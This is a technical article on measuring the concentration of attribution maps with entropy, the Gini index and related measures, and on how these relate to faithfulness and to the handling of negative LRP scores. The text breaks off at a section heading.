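# Entropy and Sparsity of Attribution Maps: What They Measure and Where They Mislead

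## Attribution maps and the claims made from their shape

An attribution map is a list or image of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine learning model. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels or small patches. Researchers draw the scores over the picture in colour and call the result a heatmap or a saliency map. They often condense a map into a single number that measures how concentrated its scores are, and some read a concentrated map as a sign that the model has understood its task.

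Attribution maps can reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant part of an image. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as statistics. Both had excellent accuracy on test images, but their maps differed greatly for some horse pictures. The network's high scores lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened significantly and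 the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

### How four methods make a map

The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the model's output is f(x). At full resolution, an attribution map is a list of scores, R₁ to R_d, one for each input number. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 50,176 positions to score. Each map is computed for one output, and an image classifier has one output per category. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained two maps from one picture of a cat and a dog. The map for the category "tiger cat" covered the cat, and the map for "boxer" covered the dog.

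Even in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, there are two candidate measures of a feature's contribution. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, scores a feature by its term in the sum, wᵢxᵢ. Sensitivity analysis scores it by wᵢ alone, the amount the output would change if the feature grew by one unit. Take f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the input (1, 0, 4). The sensitivities are 2, −3 and 0.5, so the second feature's score is the largest in magnitude. The terms are 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the output of 4, and the second feature scores zero because its value in this input is zero. A deep network has no ready-made sum of this kind, and attribution methods differ in what they use instead.

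The gradient method applies sensitivity analysis to neural networks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of a category's score with respect to each pixel, take its absolute value, and keep the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) object that this shows what would make a picture more or less like a car, when an explanation should show what in the picture is evidence for a car.

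The map's shape can also depend on the choice of output. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), students compare the map for the raw score with the map for the probability computed from it. In a yes-or-no classifier, switching to the probability multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so the map keeps its shape. When there are many categories whose probabilities sum to one, the gradient of the probability also depends on the other categories' scores, so the shape can change.

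Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled:

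IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call completeness. Integrating along a straight line is still a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists several sets of axioms that all single out Integrated Gradients, and notes that each set fixes the path in advance.

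Grad-CAM works at an inner layer of a convolutional network, a network that slides small filters across the image. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurred. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the category's score with respect to each grid and average it over all positions to get one weight per grid. They add up the weighted grids and set negative totals to zero, reasoning that those positions probably belong to other categories. In VGG, a widely used network, the grids measure 14 by 14, so a Grad-CAM map contains only 196 separate scores, which can be stretched over the whole image.

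Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse maps, divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output neuron, whose relevance is f(x), and work backwards. In the basic version each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each put in. Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and three inputs, which contributed 4, 2 and −1 to its sum of 5. They receive 8, 4 and −2, and the total is still 10. Since this holds at every neuron, the total stays the same in every layer down to the pixels:

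R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

This is LRP's conservation rule. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the output and negative relevance as evidence against it. In practice the equality is often approximate because of bias terms and small constants that prevent division by zero. Variants of the rule treat negative contributions differently.

Conservation alone does not determine the map. Splitting the same 10 units by absolute size would give the three inputs 5.7, 2.9 and 1.4. These still sum to 10, but the input that lowered the neuron's value now appears to have raised it. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample for a linear classifier and conclude that conservation guarantees neither a unique map nor a meaningful one.

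### Faithfulness, localisation and concentration

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Localisation is how much of the attribution falls on a region someone marked beforehand as correct, such as a box around the horse. Concentration is how few features hold most of the attribution, which researchers measure with entropy, the Gini index or a simple count. A map with low concentration is diffuse.

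Checking faithfulness requires examining the model, usually by running it again on altered inputs. Checking localisation requires human annotations. A researcher can compute the percentage of attribution inside an annotated box or, as in the "pointing game" that Selvaraju and colleagues adapted, check whether the highest point lands on the object. Concentration can be computed from the scores alone. Shuffling a map's scores at random across the picture would therefore leave its entropy unchanged but destroy its faithfulness.

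The tag map shows that a map can do well on some of the three properties and badly on another. It is concentrated, and the cutting and pasting suggest that it is faithful, but it would score badly on localisation against a box around the horse. Poor localisation does not necessarily indicate a fault, though. Integrated Gradients also gave weight to the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, and Sundararajan and colleagues accept that context can contribute to a prediction.

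Papers do not use these words consistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They distinguish faithfulness from compactness and observe that the two are often in tension. They define compactness as the mental effort a reader needs, although the formulas in use mostly measure the size of the explanation.

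The usual way to check faithfulness is a perturbation test, which removes or restores features in order of their scores and tracks the model's output. Samek and colleagues rank 9-by-9-pixel squares of the image from most to least relevant, overwrite them one after another with random values, and record how far the category's score has fallen after each step. Averaging the falls over all steps and images gives the "area over the perturbation curve". A map that ranks the important squares first produces an early, steep fall and so a large area. They ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, overwrote 100 squares per image (15.7% of its surface), and compared each method with a random order. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. However, overwritten images look unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may not be due to lost evidence.

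### Two meanings of understanding

The phrase "model understanding" can refer to the model's grasp of its task or to a person's grasp of the model. Here, a model grasps its task if it bases its outputs on evidence that would still hold outside its training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues use this sense when they ask whether a learned strategy is valid or depends on an accidental correlation. A person grasps a model if they can tell what it relies on and predict what it will do. Selvaraju and colleagues tested something close to this and found that maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made identical predictions.

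The Fisher vector classifier had learned little about horses, but its map helped the researchers understand the classifier fairly well. They could predict how adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari would change the classifier's output. Evidence that a map helps people understand a model is therefore not evidence that the model is good at its task. A model could also be excellent at its task without anyone being able to follow how it works.

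### What a score may reflect

A map's concentration score depends on the model, the attribution method and the input, so researchers who want to learn about the model have to hold the other two fixed. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) computed gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP maps of the same 50,000 images for 522 image classifiers of similar design. Models trained for longer generally had maps with lower entropy, whichever method was used. Since the images and methods were the same for every model, the difference comes from the models, though Chou says the reason for it is unclear.

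The attribution method can change the score even when the model and input stay the same. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features on one at a time and averages over every possible order, assigns half to each feature. The first map is as concentrated as possible, and the second is as diffuse as possible. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

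The map also depends on the input. Samek and colleagues note that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less in pictures of single objects. The input can even dominate the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the top. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back, did not change, and the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the photographed bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

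### From a concentrated map to a claim of understanding

Researchers already read meaning into concentration. Samek and colleagues hold that a good heatmap should be as sparse as possible, and use entropy as a secondary criterion for comparing methods. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) treats the entropy of a map over the source sentence as a measure of confidence in picking out the words that matter. In *V-GIFT* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, the layer with the lowest spatial entropy counts as the one with the strongest focus. (That study measures attention weights, which record how strongly one position in a network draws on others and are not attributions in the sense used here.) None of these works makes the whole argument from concentration to understanding. Written out, it runs:

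1. The map is concentrated.
2. So the model relies on few features.
3. So it has found the right evidence.
4. So it understands its task.

Calling an attribution map concentrated assumes choices about what counts as a feature (a pixel, a patch, a word), how to treat negative scores, and which formula to use.

Inferring how a model uses its features from the concentration of its map assumes that the sizes of the scores are faithful, because concentration depends on them. A test like that of Samek and colleagues uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 rank three features the same way as scores of 3, 2 and 1, but the first map is far more concentrated. The inference also assumes that the model's reliance can be divided among features. If the output is the product of two numbers, it depends on them jointly, and any split between them is a convention.

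Concluding from a map with few highlighted features that a model uses the right evidence requires two assumptions. The first is that those features are the ones relevant to the task, which someone who knows the task has to judge because the map does not contain that information. The second is that the right evidence is compact. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, where the missing strokes on the left are part of what distinguishes it from an 8. They add that statistics of the whole image can be highly informative, so the evidence for a category may not be confined to one place.

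The last step assumes that a model that uses the right evidence on these images will also use it elsewhere, and that doing so constitutes understanding.

A shorter argument, for the other meaning of understanding, is that the map is concentrated, so the explanation is short, so a person can understand the model. This argument makes no claim about whether the model uses the right evidence, but it still needs the map to be faithful. It also assumes that a shorter explanation is easier to take in, and that knowing where the important pixels are tells a reader how the model interpreted them. Selvaraju and colleagues mention a case that casts doubt on the last assumption. A Grad-CAM map easily locates the cat in a photograph, but leaves it unclear why the network called it a tiger cat in particular.

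## Entropy, the Gini index and other measures of concentration

Entropy and the Gini index both measure how unequally the total attribution is divided among features. They agree on clear cases, but in other cases one map can be more concentrated than another by entropy and less concentrated by the Gini index.

### From scores to entropy

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, gave a definition of attribution entropy that later evaluations have adopted. It first takes the absolute value of every score, so that evidence against the output counts as much as evidence for it. It then divides each absolute score by the sum of them all, which gives the feature's fractional contribution:

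pᵢ = |Rᵢ| / (|R₁| + … + |R_d|)

The contributions are never negative and add up to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution. The last step computes their Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how evenly a distribution is spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_d ln p_d)

A feature with a contribution of zero adds nothing to the entropy sum. The entropy is 0 when one feature accounts for all of the attribution, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features contribute equally.

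In the earlier example of layer-wise relevance propagation, three inputs to a neuron received 8, 4 and −2. The absolute scores are 8, 4 and 2, which sum to 14, so the contributions are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Their entropy is 0.96 nats, against a maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. (A nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and every entropy is 1.44 times as large.)

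Two conversions make entropy easier to interpret. Dividing H by ln d gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the base of the logarithm. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of features, or the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. In this example, the normalised entropy is 0.87 and the effective number of features is 2.6 out of 3.

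The conversions matter when maps differ in size. An entropy of 3 nats corresponds to about 20 equally weighted features. That is nearly all the columns in a 22-column table, where the normalised entropy is 0.97, but a tiny fraction of the positions in a picture with 50,176 positions, where it is 0.28.

Researchers who average over many inputs also have to choose between averaging the entropies and averaging the maps. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features and two maps, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each map has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the highest possible value for two features.

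### The Gini index

Economists developed the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute scores of an attribution map. They take the formula from Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a study of measures used in signal processing. With the contributions sorted from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍d₎, it is:

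G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ × (d − k + ½)/d

There is also a graphical definition. Line up the features from weakest to strongest and plot the share of features passed so far against the share of attribution they hold. If all features are equal, the plot is a straight line at 45 degrees. Otherwise it sags below that line, and the Gini index is twice the area between the two. (Chalasani and colleagues describe it as 0.5 minus the area under the curve, which gives half the value of their own formula.)

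A third version, the easiest to work out by hand, is the sum of the differences between all pairs of contributions, divided by d. For contributions of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, the differences sum to 0.86, so the Gini index is 0.29.

The Gini index rises as a map becomes more concentrated, while entropy falls. The index is 0 when all features have equal attribution. Chalasani and colleagues give its value as 1.0 when one feature has all the attribution, but the formula gives 1 − 1/d for d features. The difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels, but with ten features the maximum is 0.9.

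Hurley and Rickard arrived at the Gini index by setting six criteria for a measure of sparsity and checking fifteen measures against them. They explain the criteria in terms of wealth:

- Taking from a rich person and giving to a poorer one lowers the score, provided the two do not swap places.
- Multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor leaves the score unchanged.
- Giving everyone the same extra amount lowers it.
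- Adding an identical copy of the whole population leaves it unchanged.
- Making one person richer and richer eventually raises it.
- Adding people with no wealth raises it.

Only the Gini index met all six criteria. Two measures based on Shannon entropy met none, but both differ from the formula of Bhatt and colleagues. One squares the values before turning them into shares, and the other does not turn them into shares. Their formula meets four of the criteria when its sign is reversed so that higher means sparser. It fails the two about copying the population and adding people with no wealth.

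The copying criterion matters in practice when maps differ in resolution. Copying each cell of a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map into a block of 256 pixels gives a 224-by-224 map that looks the same. The Gini index does not change, but the entropy H rises by ln 256, or 5.5 nats. Normalising the entropy by dividing it by ln d does not fully correct for this. If the small map has an entropy of 3 nats, its normalised entropy is 0.57, while that of the enlarged copy is 0.79. The difference ln d − H, which economists call the Theil index, is the same for both maps and meets all six criteria.

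### Two maps that the scores rank differently

Suppose a picture has ten regions. In map X, one region contributes 0.55 and the other nine contribute 0.05 each. In map Z, five regions contribute 0.19 each, one contributes 0.05 and four contribute nothing.

| Measure | Map X | Map Z | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.68 | 1.73 | X |
| Entropy divided by ln 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 | X |
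| Effective number of regions | 5.3 | 5.6 | X |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.47 | Z |
| Number of regions above 0.02 | 10 | 6 | Z |
| Number of regions above 0.10 | 1 | 5 | X |

Entropy is the average of −ln p across regions, weighted by each region's share p of the attribution. In X, more than half of the attribution lies in a region where −ln p is only 0.60, and the rest lies in regions where it is 3.00. In Z, 95% of the attribution lies in regions where −ln p is 1.66. The entropy is 1.68 for X and 1.73 for Z. Z's four empty regions do not affect its entropy because they have zero weight.

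Empty regions strongly affect the Gini index. Ten regions form 45 pairs. In X, 36 of those pairs consist of two regions with 0.05 each and contribute nothing. The other nine pairs include the dominant region and differ by 0.50 each, for a total of 4.5. In Z, the differences sum to 4.7, of which 4.0 comes from pairs with exactly one empty region. Dividing these totals by ten gives a Gini index of 0.45 for X and 0.47 for Z.

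Deleting the four empty regions from Z leaves the entropy at 1.73 but lowers the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.12, because the six remaining regions are nearly equal. The same issue can arise with real data. Chalasani and colleagues point out that pictures of handwritten digits are mostly black, so even an ordinary network can have a high Gini index on them. They therefore report how much a special form of training changes the index, rather than relying on its absolute level.

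Entropy and the Gini index can disagree about whether X or Z is more unequal because the answer depends on which part of the ranking is compared. The strongest region holds 55% of the attribution in X and 19% in Z, which makes X more unequal at the top. The six weakest regions together hold 30% in X and 24% in Z, which makes Z more unequal at the bottom. If one map were more unequal at every cut-off, a series of transfers from larger contributions to smaller ones would turn it into the other. Each transfer would raise the entropy and lower the Gini index, so the two measures would agree.

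Shuffling a map's contributions among its regions changes neither its entropy nor its Gini index. Entropy is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter, and the Gini formula begins by sorting the contributions. Z's contributions can be arranged over ten regions in 1,260 ways, all with an entropy of 1.73 and a Gini index of 0.47. The five strong regions sit side by side in some of these maps and are scattered across the picture in others.

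Hurley and Rickard require any sparsity measure to be unaffected by the order of the scores, and all fifteen of theirs are. A "concentrated" map can therefore have its high scores scattered across the image. Measuring spatial compactness takes a different formula that uses the positions of the scores.

### Counts and effective complexity

A simpler approach is to count the features with a non-zero score. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses this count as a measure of complexity. The count treats tiny and huge scores alike, and Hurley and Rickard consider it completely inappropriate for noisy data. Counting only the scores above a threshold reduces the effect of noise but makes the result depend on the threshold. Z is more concentrated than X at a threshold of 0.02, but X is more concentrated at 0.10. At 0.20, X has one region above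 the threshold and Z has none.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose effective complexity, a measure that uses the model to set the cut-off. It ranks the features by absolute score, keeps the top k at their actual values and lets the others vary. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which the expected error in the prediction stays below a chosen tolerance. The contributions in X and Z are not enough to calculate it, because it depends on how the model behaves when the weaker regions change.

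One test of effective complexity compared three attribution methods on a news excerpt that a convolutional network had classified by topic: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. Each method gave non-zero scores to 25 words, so a simple count could not distinguish them, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6, respectively. The researchers then kept only that many top-scoring words for each method and replaced the rest with random words from the collection. The network's prediction stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of the trials. In this single text, the six words from Integrated Gradients therefore preserved the prediction about as well as the 17 from the plain gradient.

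Effective complexity also depends on whether the map ranks the features correctly. In another test, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used a known formula with six inputs, two of which have no effect on the result. The plain gradient had an effective complexity of 3, because one of the four active inputs made almost no difference at the chosen point. Integrated Gradients, which ranked an important input too low, had 4. Random scores had 6, more than the number of active inputs. Effective complexity is therefore low only when the prediction depends on few features and the map ranks those features highest. By contrast, entropy is zero whenever a map gives all its attribution to one feature, even an irrelevant one.

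### Measures that treat the map as a picture

Some measures are computed from the map as a saved image instead of from the contributions. One is histogram entropy, which sorts the pixels into bins by brightness and computes the Shannon entropy of the fraction of pixels in each bin. The formula is the same as for attribution entropy, but each p is the share of pixels in one bin instead of the share of attribution that one pixel holds. Histogram entropy therefore measures how varied the brightness values are.

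Attribution entropy and histogram entropy can give opposite results. If all ten regions contribute 0.10, the attribution entropy is 2.30 nats, its maximum, and the histogram entropy is 0, because all the regions fall into the same bin. If one region has all the attribution, the attribution entropy is 0 and the histogram entropy is 0.33 nats, because nine regions fall into one bin and one into another. Map X also has nine regions of one brightness and one of another, so it has the same histogram entropy of 0.33 nats, even though nearly half its attribution lies outside the strongest region. Histogram entropy also depends on the number of bins and on how the software converts scores to brightness. A paper that reports "the entropy of the heatmap" needs to specify which entropy it is.

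Samek and colleagues compared heatmaps by the size of the image file after compression. Compression programs save space by exploiting repetition and smooth changes between neighbouring pixels, so file size is the only measure here that generally changes when a map's pixels are shuffled. Scattering the pixels of a smooth patch at random, for example, makes the file larger. But file size does not measure how few features hold most of the attribution. A completely uniform map compresses to almost nothing, although it is as diffuse as a map can be. A coarse map that has been smoothly enlarged also tends to produce a small file, whatever its attribution entropy. File size also depends on the file format, resolution and colour scheme.

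### Complex maps can be faithful

Bhatt and colleagues call the entropy of a map its complexity. They want it to be low because people cannot process much information at once and an explanation should therefore use few features. Faithfulness is a separate requirement, which they measure by setting random fixed-size groups of features to a baseline value and recording how much the model's output changes. The faithfulness score is the correlation between those changes and the groups' summed attribution scores. They state that a map with equal attribution for every feature would be complex even if it were faithful.

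A model that simply adds up ten inputs shows how this can happen. If every input is 1 and the baseline is 0, each input supplies exactly a tenth of the output. The faithful map gives each a contribution of 0.10 and has the maximum entropy, 2.30. A map that gave everything to the first input would have an entropy of 0 and would be wrong about the other nine. (The faithfulness formula happens to give no value for the exactly equal map. All groups of the same size have the same total, so there is no variation to correlate. It works once the model's weights differ slightly.)

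On this reading, high entropy means that an explanation is long, which may be because the model uses many features. It does not show that the model has failed to find the right ones.

Bhatt and colleagues also describe a way to lower the entropy of existing maps. They start with several maps of the same prediction, made by different methods. The procedure moves each map's scores step by step towards the average of all the maps, and the average towards each map, for as long as the entropy keeps falling. It then keeps the lowest-entropy map it has reached, whose entropy is never higher than that of any starting map. None of these steps runs the model, so the drop in entropy is not evidence that the model works any differently.

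### How recent evaluations define the scores

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use the same basic formulas but differ in ways that affect which scores can be compared. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses Bhatt and colleagues' complexity measure without normalising the score, which therefore runs from 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of features in each dataset. A score of 2 is close to the maximum of 2.08 for a dataset with 8 features, but about half the maximum for one with 57.

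In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) examined whether explanations of language models' outputs differ in quality between texts about men and texts about women. They measured complexity with the Gini index and with a score they call sparsity, which counts the features whose importance exceeds a threshold. Despite its name, this score rises as a map becomes more diffuse, while the Gini index falls. They take a gap in complexity to mean that explanations are harder to understand for one group of texts than for the other, which assumes that longer explanations are harder to understand.

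The most extensive changes come from Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, an evaluation of 13 attribution methods on models that process scanned documents such as forms and receipts. The models' inputs are the words, their order, their position on the page and sometimes the page image. Inside the model, each piece of text is a long list of numbers, so one document can have hundreds of thousands of scores. Saifullah and colleagues combine these into one group per word for each kind of text information and one group per patch of the image. They add up the scores in each group and scale down the larger groups, so that a word made of three pieces does not count three times as much as a word made of one. They take absolute values only after this, then compute the contributions and the entropy, which they divide by log K, where K is the number of groups.

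Grouping makes the methods easier to compare. Methods that hide parts of the input and record the change in output already score groups, so without grouping, their maps would seem simpler than gradient maps merely because their units are larger. Dividing by log K makes documents of different lengths more comparable. However, because the absolute value is taken after grouping, positive and negative scores within a group cancel. A word whose parts score 5 and −5 gets zero, whereas Bhatt and colleagues' formula, applied to the separate scores, would count it as 10.

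Saifullah and colleagues adapt the other measures in the same way. They compute the Gini index over the groups and replace the threshold count with the fraction of groups whose contribution exceeds the threshold. For effective complexity, they remove groups, starting with the least important, until the output changes by more than a set amount, then report the fraction of groups that remain.

Saifullah and colleagues also checked how far the measures agree by correlating their rankings across all the datasets, models and methods. Entropy, the Gini index and the threshold fraction correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity correlated only very weakly with entropy and the Gini index, and not at all with the threshold fraction. They expected this, because effective complexity is the only one of the four that involves running the model on altered inputs. Most of the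 13 methods were statistically indistinguishable on the Gini index, even though their average ranks were far apart.

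## Positive relevance and the treatment of negative values

Entropy applies to shares of a total, and a share cannot be negative. Many attribution maps contain negative scores, so researchers have to deal with these before computing an entropy. Bhatt and colleagues take absolute values, while others discard the negative scores and normalise what remains. The same map can count as diffuse under one method and concentrated under the other. The phrase "normalised positive relevance" is ambiguous because it fits several formulas that give different results.

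### What a negative score means

In a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the sign of a score depends on which output the map explains. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the propagation can start from any of a network's outputs. The map then shows the evidence for and against the chosen output. Samek and colleagues gave a network a handwritten 3 and computed a map for the output "9". The gap in the upper left, where a 9 has a stroke that closes its loop, received negative relevance, while the gap in the lower left, which a 9 also has, received positive relevance.

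In a signed gradient map, a positive score means that raising the pixel's value would raise the output, not that the pixel is evidence for that output. Grad-CAM maps and the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues have no negative scores.

### Four ways to remove the signs

A map of ten features might have one score of 5, one of −4 and eight of 0. With absolute values, the two nonzero scores have nearly equal shares and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Rectification, which sets negative scores to zero, leaves only one nonzero score and an entropy of 0.

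*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses a third treatment. It shifts every score upwards until none is negative, then divides by the total. The example becomes 9, 0 and eight 4s, with an entropy of 2.15, close to the maximum of 2.30. The eight features that scored 0 now hold 78% of the attribution, and the feature that scored −4 holds none.

A fourth option is the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. It gives an entropy of 0.31 here. Unlike the other three treatments, it depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all ten scores by 100 raises the softmax entropy to 2.30 and leaves the other entropies unchanged.

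Rectification also affects the Gini index, because it sets negative scores to zero. If ten features have scores of equal size, five positive and five negative, the absolute values give a Gini index of 0 and the maximum entropy. After rectification, the Gini index rises to 0.5 and the entropy falls to 1.61.

The entropy of the absolute values can be split into parts. Let P be the sum of the positive scores, N the sum of the sizes of the negative scores, and s = P/(P + N). Then:

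H = h(s) + s × H₊ + (1 − s) × H₋

H₊ is the entropy of the positive scores alone, and H₋ that of the negative scores. The term h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) measures how evenly the attribution divides between the two signs, and is at most 0.69. A fall in H can therefore come entirely from the negative scores while the positive scores stay as spread out as before. Rectification prevents this by keeping only H₊. Chou's gradient entropies, for example, come from rectified maps.

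### Three scores that fit the same name

The *rectified map* divides each positive score by P, so that the positive scores sum to 1. The result is still a map, so its entropy can be calculated. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) normalises attributions this way. Summing the rectified map's values inside a marked region gives a localisation score. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) computes this score for boxes around objects, dividing the positive relevance inside the box by all the positive relevance in the image.

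The *positive share*, P/(P + N), is the fraction of all attribution, for and against, that supports the output. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) uses the corresponding negative share at each neuron inside a network.

The *positive-to-output ratio* is P/f(x), where f(x) is the explained output. Since LRP scores sum to the output, f(x) equals P − N. For a positive output, the ratio is therefore 1 when there is no opposing evidence, and it grows without limit as the opposing evidence N approaches the supporting evidence P. Dividing by f(x) is an established way to normalise signed maps. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, define relevance scores that sum to 1 and can be negative. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gets the same scale by starting the propagation from 1 instead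 of from the output. The positive scores in such a map sum to P/f(x).

Attribution maps with very different scores can explain the same output. For an output of 1, one map could have scores of +5 and −4 and another a single score of +1, since both sum to 1.

| Quantity | +5 and −4 | +1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rectified map | 1 | 1 |
| Positive share | 0.56 | 1 |
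| Positive-to-output ratio | 5 | 1 |
| Entropy with absolute values | 0.69 | 0 |
| Entropy after dropping negatives | 0 | 0 |

The rectified maps are identical, with all the relevance on one feature, although strong positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in one case and the other has no negative contributions. The positive share and the positive-to-output ratio both differ between the two cases. When the scores sum to a positive output, either measure can be computed from the other, but the positive share is easier to handle in practice. Nam and colleagues found that dividing by the signed sum broke down because the positive and negative contributions were each much larger than their difference, so they divide by the absolute sum instead.

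A negative denominator also causes a problem, because it reverses the signs of the values it divides. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) gives the example of a neuron whose inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, for a sum of −1. Dividing by the sum turns the −3 into +3, so the input that lowered the neuron's value most appears to have raised it most. Dividing by the absolute sum, 7, keeps the sign and gives −0.43. Likewise, dividing a whole map by a negative output reverses every sign in it. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by requiring the total to be positive.

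*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) normalises positive relevance in two ways. It studies networks whose weights are random, so one picture yields many maps. It divides positive relevance by the largest value in any of those maps so that it can apply a common cut-off of 0.05. For its localisation test, it instead computes the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the object. Dividing a single map by its own maximum gives scores whose sum ranges from 1 to the number of features and rises as the map becomes more diffuse. Dividing by the map's total positive relevance gives scores that always sum to 1. Papers that report normalised positive relevance therefore need to state the divisor.

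### When the propagation rule sets the score

The positive share looks like a property of the model, but some LRP rules largely determine it in advance. The αβ rule, unlike the basic rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ and input j contributes zⱼₖ to it, the input receives:

(α × zⱼₖ⁺ / Σ zⱼₖ⁺ − β × zⱼₖ⁻ / Σ zⱼₖ⁻) × Rₖ

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, z⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all the neuron's inputs. *EVO-LRP* (2025) states the rule in this form, with α − β = 1 so that total relevance stays the same. Samek and colleagues write a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so their setting of 2 and −1 is the same as α = 2 and β = 1 here.

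In the earlier example, a neuron has relevance 10 and its inputs contribute 4, 2 and −1. With weights of 2 and −1, the two positive inputs receive 13.3 and 6.7 and the negative input receives −10, so the positive share is 20/30, or 2/3. Changing the last contribution from −1 to −5 leaves all three scores the same, because the weights fix the total for each group and the contributions only determine how that total is divided within the group. With these weights, any neuron with positive relevance and inputs of both signs therefore gives a positive share of 2/3, whatever the network has learned. Under the basic rule, changing the contribution from −1 to −5 lowers the positive share from 0.86 to 0.55.

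The positive-only rule sets α = 1 and β = 0, so the positive inputs receive all the relevance and the positive share is always 1. For a single neuron, the share is also fixed at intermediate settings. It is 0.83 when β = 0.25 and 0.75 when β = 0.5.

### Several layers

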